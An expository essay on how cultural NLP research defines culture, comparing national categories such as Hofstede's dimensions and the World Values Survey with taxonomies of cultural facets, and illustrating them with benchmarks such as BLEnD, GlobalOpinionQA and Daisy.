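# Defining Culture in Natural Language Processing: National Categories and Constructed Accounts

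## What cultural NLP is and how it stands in for culture

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for reading, writing and translating human language. Most of these programs are now language models. A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict which word comes next, and with further training it can use that skill to answer questions, draft letters or hold a conversation. Cultural NLP is research that builds or evaluates these programs for cultural knowledge and culturally fitting behaviour. The field is young, but *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a March 2026 search of the main archive of NLP papers for "culture" or "cultural" found more than 700 papers from the previous two years.

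Researchers in cultural NLP worry that models learn mostly from English text, much of it from Western countries, and may then give fluent answers in Hausa or Sundanese that fit few speakers of those languages. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, mention practical failures, such as shopping agents that buy food against the user's religious dietary laws and image generators that don't show the local currency when they draw money. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, raise more diffuse concerns, that users will lose trust in a chatbot and abandon it, and that models which favour dominant cultures will slowly make other cultures more like the dominant ones.

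Researchers broadly agree that they want "culturally competent" systems, but the phrase covers aims that can conflict. Zhou and colleagues identify four. A system should adapt its output to the cultural setting, but it should also be discerning, avoiding adaptation that would be unwelcome or stereotypical. (Speakers of a regional dialect, for instance, may want a program to understand their dialect but not write in it.) It should be inclusive, covering many cultures, and nuanced, covering each in depth. Few projects have the resources for both large international surveys, which provide breadth, and local informants, who provide depth.

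Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether a system meets any of these aims. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same test. The answer key is more controversial for culture than for arithmetic. Suppose a team wants to test a model on Nigerian culture. The team has to decide whether a banker in Lagos and a farmer near Kano belong in the same sample, whether to ask them about food or about respect for elders, and which answer to put in the key when the two disagree. Each decision is part of the benchmark's definition of culture, even if the team never writes that definition down.

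### Older definitions

In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined culture in *Primitive Culture* as a "complex whole" that includes knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and any other abilities and habits people acquire as members of a society. This definition is essentially a list, which is easy to turn into a questionnaire. It is less helpful for understanding how the items relate to each other or where one society ends and the next begins.

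In 1952 Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn published a book that collected 164 definitions of culture and sorted them by emphasis. Some listed the contents of culture, as Tylor had, while others stressed inheritance from the past, rules of conduct, psychological adjustment or the pattern that connects the parts.

Later anthropologists emphasized shared meaning more. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), Clifford Geertz borrowed the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of boys who contract an eyelid. The movement looks the same on camera whether it is a twitch, a wink to a friend or a parody of somebody else's wink, and only a person who knows the local code can tell which it is. A "thin" description reports only the movement, while a "thick" one adds what it meant to the people involved. Adilazuarda and colleagues apply this distinction to language technology. A statement of the form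 "people of type X believe Y" is thin because it leaves out how those people understand the belief and its setting.

Very little of this debate reached cultural NLP. Adilazuarda and colleagues read 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 on culture in large language models and found that none explicitly defined it. The papers that did describe culture usually called it the way of life that distinguishes one group from others. That description is compatible with both Tylor's and Geertz's accounts, which may be part of its appeal. But researchers can't measure a way of life directly, so they measure something else as a proxy.

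### Boundary proxies and content proxies

A measurable stand-in for culture is a cultural proxy. There are two sorts, and most studies need one of each.

A boundary proxy, such as nationality, language, religion or ethnicity, stands in for who belongs to a culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these demographic proxies and also include age, gender, race, social class and combinations such as the Indian middle class. A content proxy, such as values, norms, food, etiquette or artefacts, stands in for what a culture contains. They call these semantic proxies. A researcher who studies the festivals of a particular country uses festivals as the content proxy and the country as the boundary proxy, and could have changed either without changing the other.

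Adilazuarda and colleagues reproduce a typical test prompt from earlier work. The experimenter inserts the name of a country and asks whether people there believe that claiming government benefits to which one is not entitled is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. The question comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The country name sets the boundary of the culture, the attitude to claiming benefits supplies its content, and the survey's results for that country can serve as the answer key.

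Researchers seem to have chosen proxies out of habit and convenience. Of the 90 papers, 37 used a geographical region as the boundary, 35 used a language and 17 used both. The regions were often countries, which overlap heavily with languages. Of the 55 papers that had a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values. One reason is that ready-made surveys exist for values, while nobody had built large datasets on topics such as kinship terms or pronoun use. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that the choice of boundaries also reflects Western discussions of diversity and inclusion, so race and gender appear often and caste hardly at all.

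Proxies can still be legitimate. Adilazuarda and colleagues say that comparing a region with "the West" is sociologically problematic because the West contains as many groups and practices as anywhere else, but they defend the comparison as a practical way to show how badly models represent non-Western life. That seems right, within limits. If a model knows almost nothing about Ethiopian food, even a crude sample of Ethiopians will reveal it. But when a model does fairly well, it is harder to tell whether the remaining errors come from the model or the proxy.

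### One question from one benchmark

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, built one of the more careful benchmarks of everyday cultural knowledge, which makes it a good place to watch the choices being made. It covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. One of its questions is about the holiday on which all the members of a family tend to reunite. For each place, five people gave answers, up to three each. These were the leading answers in six of the places:

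| Country or region | Leading answers, with votes |
|---|---|
| United States | Thanksgiving 4, Christmas 2 |
| United Kingdom | Christmas 5 |
| South Korea | Chuseok (a harvest festival) 5, Lunar New Year 5 |
| Indonesia | Eid al-Fitr 4, Christmas 3, New Year 2 |
| West Java | Eid al-Fitr 4, "Eid holiday" 1, Christmas 1 |
| Northern Nigeria | Eid holiday 4, Christmas 3 |

Myung and colleagues use the state as the boundary for Indonesian culture. They started from a template that referred to "your country" and replaced those words with a name, so the item on family holidays treats Indonesia as a single place with a typical one. But their benchmark also includes Assam, Northern Nigeria and West Java, which are parts of countries. West Java is a province of Indonesia, so the benchmark contains both a culture and a region inside it. When the team compared answers across all 500 questions, Indonesia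 and West Java were among the pairs with the most overlap, as were the United States and the United Kingdom.

At least two native annotators per place wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sports, family, education, work life, and holidays/celebrations/leisure. The team told them to avoid stereotypical subjects and to prefer questions with short, concrete answers. It then removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country. This filter makes the countries comparable, since all of them get the same questions, but it also removes whatever is peculiar to a place, which many people would consider the most cultural part. The topic of family reunions passed the filter because people have them everywhere, or at least because the question presupposes that they do.

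Myung and colleagues recruited forty people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to answer the Indonesian questions, with five people answering each question. All were native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the country. Four in five were under 40, none was over 60, and more than three-quarters had a university degree. The paper reports their gender, age, education and length of residence, but not their religion, which is probably the most relevant detail for this question. Roughly one Indonesian in ten is Christian, and Christmas got three of a possible five votes. Since Eid and Christmas have seven votes between them, at least two of the five people must have named both. This suggests that some were describing the country in general and not their own families, and the question doesn't specify which they should describe.

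For eight of the places, the team could not find enough people on a crowdsourcing platform, so it directly recruited five people for each to answer every question. The five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and the five people from Assam were all women. Four people in each of these groups had master's degrees. Three of the five recruited for North Korea had spent less than half their lives there. Myung and colleagues list the small number of annotators first among the study's limitations and say that they do not claim to represent all speakers of any language or all residents of any region.

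The last choice is what to count as the correct answer. Myung and colleagues told annotators that no answer was correct or incorrect, but a benchmark needs an answer key, and they made two.

In the short-answer format, a model gets the point if its response contains any answer that the annotators gave. Write s(q) = 1 when that happens for question q and s(q) = 0 when it does not. The score for a country is then the average over its question set Q, as a percentage:

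S = (100 / |Q|) × Σ s(q)

Votes play no part in this. "New Year", with two votes, earns the same point as "Eid al-Fitr" with four.

In the multiple-choice format, the correct answer is the one with the most votes, and the three wrong options come from other countries' answers. A wrong option cannot resemble anything the target country's own annotators said. For Indonesia, Eid al-Fitr is the correct answer and Thanksgiving or Chuseok could be a wrong one. Christmas cannot appear at all because Indonesian annotators also gave it, although the other format accepts it as an answer. The team also dropped every question from this format on which each answer had only one vote, reasoning that the country had no typical answer. The multiple-choice test therefore covers only the parts of life on which at least two of a handful of people agreed.

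They often disagreed. On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of 5, ranging from 2.78 in Northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different names for the same thing as separate answers. In West Java, for example, "Eid holiday" is the local name for Eid al-Fitr, and merging the two would have made the vote unanimous if they came from different people. Much of the remaining disagreement is presumably real, and Myung and colleagues read it as a sign of diverse perspectives within each country.

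The choice of key perhaps matters little for ranking places. Across countries and regions, the models' average scores on English short answers and on multiple choice correlated at 0.98, so the two keys put the places in nearly the same order. The gap between countries was also too large for scoring to explain. The 2024 models, since replaced, averaged 79.22% on questions about the United States and 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The American key had more different answers per question on average, 4.38 against 2.55 for Ethiopia, which gave a model more ways to be right. But the key for Assam had 4.65, and models did poorly there too. Five annotators and a majority rule cannot settle whether a model that answers "Christmas" has made a mistake about Indonesia or has correctly described a minority of Indonesians.

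### What researchers concede

Like Myung and colleagues, other researchers often admit that their stand-ins for culture are imperfect. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and recorded which proxies the papers used. They present the review as an illustration of the state of the field, not an exhaustive survey, so the percentages are only illustrative.

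Nationality served as the cultural boundary in 36% of the papers. The limitation researchers acknowledged most often, in 40% of papers, was that their dataset covered only a few cultures. In 37%, they said their chosen proxy was a limited representation of culture, and in 28%, that their boundaries were too coarse to capture variation within groups. These two limitations often appeared together. In 14%, researchers worried that they might have collected stereotypes and labelled them cultural knowledge, and in 12% (seven papers), they said their data could not reflect cultural change.

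These figures count only the limitations that papers report, so they are a poor measure of how common the problems are. Hardly any benchmark updates itself, so the lack of change over time must affect far more than seven papers. The figures better reflect what researchers have noticed. Finer boundaries do not remove the problems either. The IndoCulture paper, one of the 57, presents a benchmark that separates eleven Indonesian provinces, but it still lists coverage and cultural change among its limitations. The paper on NormAd, a test of whether models can adapt to social norms, acknowledges five of the problems, including the use of a proxy for culture, coarse categories and the lack of change over time.

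Zhou and colleagues think the same limitations recur because the field lacks a theory of culture, and they propose to take one from sociocultural linguistics. The percentages alone do not establish this. Narrow coverage, the most frequent complaint, could simply result from a shortage of money and annotators, and the first remedy Myung and colleagues propose for their own benchmark is to recruit more people from more places. More annotators would help researchers estimate how many Indonesians reunite at Christmas, but not decide whether the Indonesian answer should be the majority's or whether "Indonesian" was the right group to ask about. Those last two questions do look theoretical.

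### The position in 2026

Three publications from 2026 suggest that the reliance on proxies has continued, though they provide different kinds of evidence and none repeats the count by Zhou and colleagues.

The broadest survey, by Chakraborty and colleagues, covers over 375 papers up to the end of 2025, more than half of them from that year. Of these, 320 contributed datasets. The team sorted the methods of making cultural data into asking people, adapting existing text and images, drawing on cultural research, and generating material with machine translation or language models. Researchers used cultural research least. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that dataset builders still rely more on coarse proxies than on conceptual frameworks from social science, and suspect that they sacrifice rigour for scale and convenience. The inference is reasonable, but it may overstate the rigour of the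 minority who did use cultural research. Their sources include the World Values Survey and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which researchers commonly use to compare countries, so a dataset can be based on social science and still divide culture by nation.

The survey also shows that a field can manage without a definition. Chakraborty and colleagues decline to offer one and let each paper's authors decide whether their work was cultural NLP. They report that many researchers, in their sections on future work, call for replacing static, monolithic labels with finer geographical and social categories. Many also call for more coverage, which is easiest to get with the labels they want to replace.

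In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) similarly finds, from a selective reading of more than 50 papers, that researchers rarely model culture directly. They approximate it through things such as countries, prompt languages, values surveys, food and rituals. He thinks this is to some extent unavoidable, and that the danger is mistaking a small part of a culture for the whole. He also cites a 2025 review by Wu and colleagues of 105 benchmarks for cultural alignment, meaning the degree to which a model's answers match those of a given human group. They found that the benchmarks concentrate heavily on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, and cover subcultures and minorities much less.

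Under the annotation guide for *ExCAM* (2026), a project on measuring cultural awareness, a text is culture-related if it contains at least one demographic proxy, explicit or implied, from which a reader can infer the group in question. Adilazuarda and colleagues introduced the term to describe what researchers were using in place of a definition, but the guide uses it as the definition. Even a question about technology or mathematics can qualify if the demographics are clear, so the subject of the text hardly matters. ExCAM's team clearly knew the risk, since the guide lists as an error the assumption that all members of a culture share the same beliefs. But the team still needed a rule that an annotator could apply in a few seconds, and this one was available.

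The debate has three main positions on what should replace or justify such rules. The national-culture account holds that nations have central cultural tendencies that researchers can measure and compare, so a country is a rough but usable unit. Those who favour a fuller taxonomy hold that culture consists of many elements, from values to ways of speaking, and that the field mainly needs to list and organise them better. The constructed account holds that people produce, contest and change culture as they deal with one another, so any fixed border or inventory fits it only for a moment, at best.

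## The case for treating nations as cultural units

The national-culture account grew up in cross-cultural psychology and survey research, decades before it was applied to language models. Its best-known version comes from Geert Hofstede, who defines culture in an essay for the Spanish bank BBVA's OpenMind website as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group or category of people from others. The group can be a nation, a region, an occupation or a firm, but Hofstede does not think these all have the same kind of culture. People join a firm as adults, more or less by choice, and learn its practices on the job. Hardly anyone chooses their nation, and he argues that by about the age of ten, children have absorbed most of their basic values from family, neighbourhood and early schooling, largely without noticing.

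Hofstede compares culture to an onion. The outer layers are symbols, heroes and rituals, which outsiders can see but may not understand. The core is values, meaning strong feelings about what is good or evil, clean or dirty, normal or abnormal. In his view, nations differ mainly in their values, while firms differ mainly in the outer layers. This helps explain why researchers in this tradition ask about obedience and religion more than about food. In this model, a benchmark question about family holidays concerns one of the more superficial parts of a culture.

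### Hofstede's country scores

In a 2014 keynote, Hofstede recalled inheriting more than 100,000 questionnaires on work values from a former employer, IBM. They came from carefully matched samples of employees in 40 countries. Because the respondents all worked for the same company, nationality was the most obvious remaining difference between them. However, Smith and Bond (2019) point out in *Cultures and Persons* that the questions came from a staff-morale survey and not from any theory of culture, so nobody can be certain that they capture the most important differences between countries.

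Hofstede first compared individuals and could make little sense of the results. He then took the average answer to each question in each country and looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together from one country to the next. Each bundle of such questions became a dimension, on which he could give every country a score. He found four:

- power distance, which concerns how a society deals with inequality
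- uncertainty avoidance, which concerns stress about an unknown future
- individualism versus collectivism, which concerns how tightly people belong to groups such as the family
- masculinity versus femininity, which concerns how a society divides emotional roles between men and women.

He later added long-term versus short-term orientation and indulgence versus restraint. The scores run from 0 to 100 and cover 76 to 93 countries, depending on the dimension.

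Hofstede's fifth dimension came from a survey by the psychologist Michael Harris Bond and Chinese colleagues. Bond, then in Hong Kong, worried that Western researchers were finding Western dimensions, so the group wrote its own values survey, which local researchers gave to students in 23 countries. Three of its four dimensions correlated with Hofstede's. The fourth was new, and Hofstede renamed it long-term orientation. His uncertainty avoidance dimension did not appear. In Hofstede's view, each survey missed a dimension because it lacked the questions that would have revealed it. What researchers find therefore depends partly on what they ask. Hofstede accepts this. He calls both "culture" and its dimensions constructs, and he says there is no single correct set of dimensions.

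Hofstede judges a construct by whether it predicts anything. He counts more than 400 significant correlations between his first five dimensions and other facts about countries. For instance, people in individualist countries walk faster and use the word "I" more often. Smith and Bond cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, with 87 significant country-level effects for individualism–collectivism and a mean effect size of 0.46. That record is respectable, but a count of significant correlations is hard to judge without knowing how many correlations researchers tested. Individualist countries also tend to be rich, so wealth could account for some of the associations.

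Hofstede's allies also have doubts about his model. Minkov, who had helped write its most recent version, says in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had ever fully replicated it. He responded with a better survey, of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, and kept the country as the unit.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

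By 2014 Hofstede preferred the World Values Survey (WVS) to his own IBM data. The survey samples each country's general population instead of one company's staff, usually at least 1,000 people at a time, and runs every few years. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map the world's cultures. A recent version, the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), covers 111 countries and societies, according to idw, a German science news service.

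The map's first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how freely people plan their lives without regard to obligations to kin. People at the survival end stress economic and physical security and show less trust and tolerance. According to *Cultural values*, a study of health that uses the same data, both axes come from a factor analysis of ten survey items. Factor analysis replaces many correlated answers with a few underlying scores.

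The World Values Survey reports that countries keep roughly the same positions relative to one another, while populations that grow richer and better educated tend to move towards secular and self-expression values. It calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression". The movement is an empirical finding, but whether it is moral progress is a value judgement that factor analysis cannot settle.

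The map represents each country as a single point, so the Indonesians who named Eid in Myung and colleagues' benchmark would share a point with those who named Christmas. A defender of the map has to explain why that point describes something real and is not merely an average of people who differ.

### From averages to a gravitational field

*On "Nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest explanation of why nations can be treated as cultural units. It responds to critics who say that nations are too diverse internally, and explain too little of the variation between people, to be meaningful units of culture. Bond and Minkov are also co-authors, so the paper brings together the traditions of Hofstede and of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map.

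Proponents of national categories start from the definition of culture. Because culture is collective by nature, they think it is a mistake to look for it in the differences between individuals. If one Dane is more devout than her neighbour, that is a fact about the two of them, whereas Danish culture, if it exists, must belong to Danes as a group.

The next step is what they call the "miracle of aggregation". Individual answers contain a good deal of noise: people misread questions, answer in a bad mood or have unusual life histories. Averaging removes most of it. Write one person's answer as

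x = m + g + e

where m is the national tendency, g is what the person shares with a smaller group such as a region, class or religion, and e is peculiar to that person. In a random sample of n people, the personal parts nearly cancel out, leaving a typical error of s/√n, where s is their spread. With a spread of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, a sample of 1,000 leaves an error of about 0.08 points. Even a modest difference between two countries will then stand out clearly.

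This arithmetic deals with e but not with g. If a country's north is devout and its south is not, a larger sample gives a more precise average of the two but does not make the regions more alike. Akaliyski and colleagues therefore also need to claim that smaller groups stay fairly close to the national tendency. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws individuals into orbit around a centre as they grow up. On this view, other forces also act on people, but subcultures move within the limited orbit of the national culture.

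The gravity metaphor needs a mechanism, and Smith and Bond provide most of one. They suggest that national scores reflect institutions that have developed over time, such as schooling, laws, work organisations, family relations and languages. Children across a country often follow the same curriculum and learn to write the same standard language. As adults they marry, inherit and claim benefits under the same laws, and they follow much of the same news. They don't have to agree with each other to be shaped by these institutions. Two people who disagree about their country's abortion law can still understand the question more similarly to each other than to someone who grew up under a different law.

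Akaliyski and colleagues support the argument with data from the World Values Survey. They find that individuals' values cluster in concentric circles around the national centre. When they average people's values by town or region, they find that nationality explains most of the remaining variation. This result depends on averaging first, since individuals vary far more than the averages do. They also report that ethnicity, language and religion explain a negligible amount beyond nationality.

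The concentric circles are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any set of people will cluster around its own average, even an arbitrary one such as people born in March. Stronger evidence is that the national centres lie apart and that groups within a country tend to lie near their own country's centre. This holds for various groups in five large countries, which form distinct national clusters. We would expect this pattern if nations had some influence on the people in them, but it could also arise if similar people had ended up in the same state to begin with.

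### Countries and individuals

None of this is a claim about what a particular person believes. The ecological fallacy is to infer that a relationship found between groups also holds between the individuals in them. McSweeney (2013), a critic of national-culture research, gives the example of concluding that any Japanese person is a collectivist because researchers rate Japan as collectivist.

An invented example shows that a pattern between countries can be reversed within them. Two countries have three people each, and everyone answers two questions. In one country the pairs of answers are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). In the other they are (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4). The country averages are (2, 2) and (5, 5), so the country that scores higher on one question also scores higher on the other. But within each country, people who score higher on one question score lower on the other. Both patterns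 are real, but someone who relied only on the averages to predict how people within a country compare would be wrong about every pair.

Hofstede also warns in his essay that the questions that form a national dimension usually do not correlate across individuals, and sometimes correlate in the opposite direction. Smith and Bond write that national scores can roughly describe the context in which people live but cannot predict how an individual in the sample will behave. *Comparative culturology and cross-cultural psychology* goes further and treats the comparison of societies and the comparison of individual minds as separate fields that need different methods to validate their measures.

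This defence protects the account from many objections but makes it somewhat less useful, because a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time. If a user in Osaka asks how to refuse an invitation from her boss, Japan's score on individualism gives the system some idea of the setting but almost no idea of what she would like to say.

Defenders also differ on what the scores represent. Hofstede's "programming of the mind" implies that compatriots share something mental. Smith and Bond think this reading has become hard to sustain, because values vary so much more between individuals than between national samples. They regard the scores as indicators of an underlying social structure, which doesn't require a consensus on values. Bond was an author of both this article and the one on gravitational fields two years later, so he evidently saw no contradiction between them, but the structural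 reading is easier to defend.

### Borders that cut across peoples

Many states did not form around a single people. Van Pinxteren (2019) notes in *National Culture and Africa Revisited* that colonial powers created the present African states with little regard for language or culture, and split communities between them. Yoruba people live in both Nigeria and Benin, and Ewe people in both Ghana and Togo. If nationality is only an administrative fact in such places, a benchmark for "Nigerian culture" groups people by arbitrary borders rather than by a shared culture.

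Defenders accept the history but answer that the states have had decades to shape the people inside them. After independence, governments set out to create nations, and Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021) argue in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures* that this largely succeeded. They compared 85 ethnolinguistic groups in 25 African countries on attitudes to gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners, authority and religion. The groups clustered by country, and no cluster joined members of the same people across a border. Differences between groups within a country tended to be smaller in richer countries (a correlation of −0.54 with income per person) and larger where more men worked in agriculture.

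The correlation with income fits the idea that modern economies and states make their populations more alike. But it comes from comparing different countries, not from following any of them over time, so it can't establish that development caused this similarity. The choice of attitudes also matters, because governments legislate on homosexuality and campaign on immigration, and one would expect the state to influence views on both. Two Ewe villages on either side of the border might differ in their views of foreigners and still bury their dead in the same way. Van Pinxteren, who used a wider set of questions and 35 countries, found more mixed results.

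The answer also changes what the national-culture account describes. If schools and governments made Ghanaian culture within living memory, it is not an ancient inheritance that happened to fall within the border. Nations can still be useful units on this view, but only while institutions keep shaping them.

### How language models got a score for each country

Cultural NLP adopted both the surveys and the country averages. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced an influential early example, the dataset GlobalOpinionQA. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey. The team chose these surveys because they were based on serious social science, included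 respondents from across the world, and had an easily scored format.

The test compares two sets of percentages. One is the probability that the model assigns to each answer, and the other is the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Call these distributions P and Q, and let M be the average of the two. *CultureBank* (2024), a later project that reused the test, writes out the measure of how far apart they are, the Jensen–Shannon distance:

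JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) )

Here D(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all answers, and it grows as P departs from M. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD is 0 when the model and the country give identical distributions and 1 when they have no answer in common. The similarity on one question is 1 − JSD, and a model's score for a country is its average similarity over all questions.

One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. Suppose for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy. Then P = (0.0135, 0.9865), Q = (0.412, 0.588) and M = (0.213, 0.787). This makes D(P‖M) about 0.267 and D(Q‖M) about 0.145. Their average is 0.206, its square root is 0.45, and the similarity is therefore 0.55. The same calculation for the other two countries that Durmus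 and colleagues mention gives:

| Respondents | Chose "a strong economy" | Distance from the model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The model's answer is closest to the Americans' here, but still not close, because the model was almost certain about a question that divides Americans nearly in half. The score at least reflects this division, which an answer key based on the majority would not. To get full marks for Russia, a model would have to assign about 17% probability to democracy. But the score does not show who the 17% are, so it cannot distinguish a country whose cities favour democracy and whose villages favour the economy from one where every household is split.

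Across all the questions, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers moved towards that country's. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not move the answers towards those of the corresponding country. Naming a country therefore steered this model better than using its language, though this is evidence more about the model's training than about culture.

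Naming the country could also produce a caricature. Asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%. About 31% of Russians had given that answer, while 42.1% had called it morally acceptable. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging within a country hides a great deal of disagreement, and described the averaging as a simplifying assumption.

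That model is no longer in use, but other papers have adopted the method. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) applied the dataset to nine open models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. All nine models' answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before this training, and closer to Americans' afterwards. The paper describes its measure as one minus the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, without taking the square root. If that description is accurate, the American similarity in the example above would be 0.79 rather than 0.55, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

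More recent work has kept the country as the unit. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 aligned about equally well with the six countries it matched best, even though those countries differed somewhat. The paper suggests that the model had learned an average cross-country view and was not very sensitive to particular countries. This evidence is only suggestive, since the top countries in a ranking usually have similar scores. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tests a way of adjusting a model's answers without retraining it, and measures success by how close the answers are to public opinion in 15 countries. Each country counts equally in the result, including one with only 42 usable questions, and the scores are not comparable with those from other versions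 of the test.

### The practical case

A developer could reject Hofstede's theory of mental programming and still use country labels. Smith and Bond say researchers have concentrated on nations for "purely pragmatic reasons": survey organisations already sample people by country, and figures on wealth or inequality that can serve as a check are also available by country. A team that wanted to compare models on the opinions of coastal fishing communities would first have to survey those communities itself.

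Many uses of language models are also national. Tax offices, school systems and courts have jurisdictions, and a system that serves them has to give answers that are correct for that jurisdiction. One question that volunteers wrote for an earlier Danish test was whether people may pick mushrooms in the forest. Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) object in *Daisy* that this tests legal or practical knowledge, not culture. That may be so, but someone who wants to pick mushrooms in Denmark still needs the answer for Denmark.

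Daisy is a benchmark of Danish culture. It draws on a canon of 108 works, from Bronze Age finds to pop music, that committees of experts chose for the Danish government in 2006. A language model wrote questions from the Wikipedia page on each work, and a native speaker with a background in anthropology checked them, leaving 741 pairs of questions and answers. Some questions ask who composed a song or designed a chair, and others ask for the dimensions of a work of art. The best of five open models scored 0.27 out of 1 on a measure of word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

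Nielsen and colleagues accept that culture resists simple quantification, but argue that avoiding systematic assessment altogether is "untenable" because developers need something to measure to keep their systems from falling back on American or broadly Western assumptions. They propose starting with established dimensions of national culture, citing Hofstede, which they treat as having some evidence behind them but not as a full description.

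Their benchmark does not depend on those dimensions. A question about who designed the Panton chair has a correct answer, Verner Panton, whatever Danes think about hierarchy and even if most of them don't know it. Nielsen and colleagues also criticise the earlier test for asking what Danish families are like, since any answer would ignore differences of class, region and generation. They keep the nation as a boundary while avoiding claims about what its members share. The drawback is that a state-appointed committee decides what counts, and they concede that the canon favours officially approved heritage over everyday life and subcultures.

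The reply is convincing against anyone who would rather not measure at all, but less convincing against someone who wants to measure a different group, such as Danish Muslims or teenagers in Aarhus, because the need for a starting point does not show that it must be a nation. However, that critic would still have to find respondents and pay for the survey, while national samples already exist for most countries.

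## The case for a fuller taxonomy, and why the facets resist unification

The argument over nations is mainly about where one culture ends and another begins. Some researchers think the contents of a culture need more attention. A quiz on Danish furniture designers and a survey of Danish attitudes to authority both count as tests of Danish culture, though they share little besides the country. These researchers think the field can repair its incomplete definition by listing the elements of culture and stating which ones each test covers.

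Adilazuarda and colleagues think that culture has too many sides for a unified definition to be possible, or at least that one is "virtually impossible". They ask researchers to name their proxies instead. To organise the content proxies, they borrow a list of 21 semantic domains, which are areas of vocabulary whose use depends heavily on culture. The domains include food, clothing and emotions, but also time, quantity, kinship, the body and the house. They found no studies of language models on most of the less obvious ones. One of their examples is Hindi, where the choice of pronoun depends on the social setting. An early version of ChatGPT had learned only a simplified form of this choice. A model could match Indian survey answers on respect for elders and still use the wrong pronoun when addressing an older person.

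### Three schemes and one wedding invitation

Other researchers have proposed their own lists, and an invented example helps to compare them. A woman in Chennai asks a chatbot to draft the invitation to her daughter's wedding. She wants formal wording, with the grandparents' names near the top and the auspicious hour that an astrologer chose. The card will not mention gifts, because the guests know to bring cash. She will also send it to some distant colleagues as a courtesy, though neither she nor the colleagues expect them to come.

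*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) divides culture into four dimensions. The first, linguistic form and style, is how people express something. For instance, a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative that would sound rude in English. The second, common ground, is the knowledge people can take for granted in each other. The third, aboutness, is what people care to talk about. Beer reviews, a standard test for programs that detect opinions, mean little in a place where nobody drinks beer. The fourth, objectives or values, is what people strive for.

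Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) use a longer list with three branches in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*. The ideational branch contains concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems or films. The linguistic branch contains dialects and styles. The social branch contains relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics. Liu and her co-authors added the social branch because they thought earlier work had neglected it, although anthropologists usually treat interaction between people as central to culture.

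AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, sort tests of culture by how each test frames it. A test can treat culture as knowledge (such as facts and traditions), preference (shared attitudes), dynamics (what people do with language in a particular situation) or bias (the stereotypes that a model repeats). They introduced the bias category specifically for evaluating language technology, and it describes a fault in the model more than a part of anybody's culture.

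One plausible way to sort the invitation is:

| Feature of the invitation | Four dimensions (2022) | Three branches (2025) | Four framings (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording and the grandparents' names | Linguistic form; values | Style; relationship | Dynamics |
| The auspicious hour | Aboutness; common ground | Concepts; knowledge | Knowledge |
| The unstated custom of giving cash | Common ground | Knowledge; norms | Knowledge |
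| The parents' say in the match | Values | Values; norms | Preference |
| A card sent only as a courtesy | Common ground; linguistic form | Relationship; communicative goals | Dynamics |
| A chatbot's assumption that the couple did not choose each other | Values, under fairness | Values, under bias | Bias |

Each scheme makes a distinction that the others blur. Communicative goals best describe the courtesy card, which is sent to show respect rather than to get the guest to attend. Aboutness covers whether the card should mention the hour an astrologer chose. Only AlKhamissi et al. give the chatbot's prejudice its own category.

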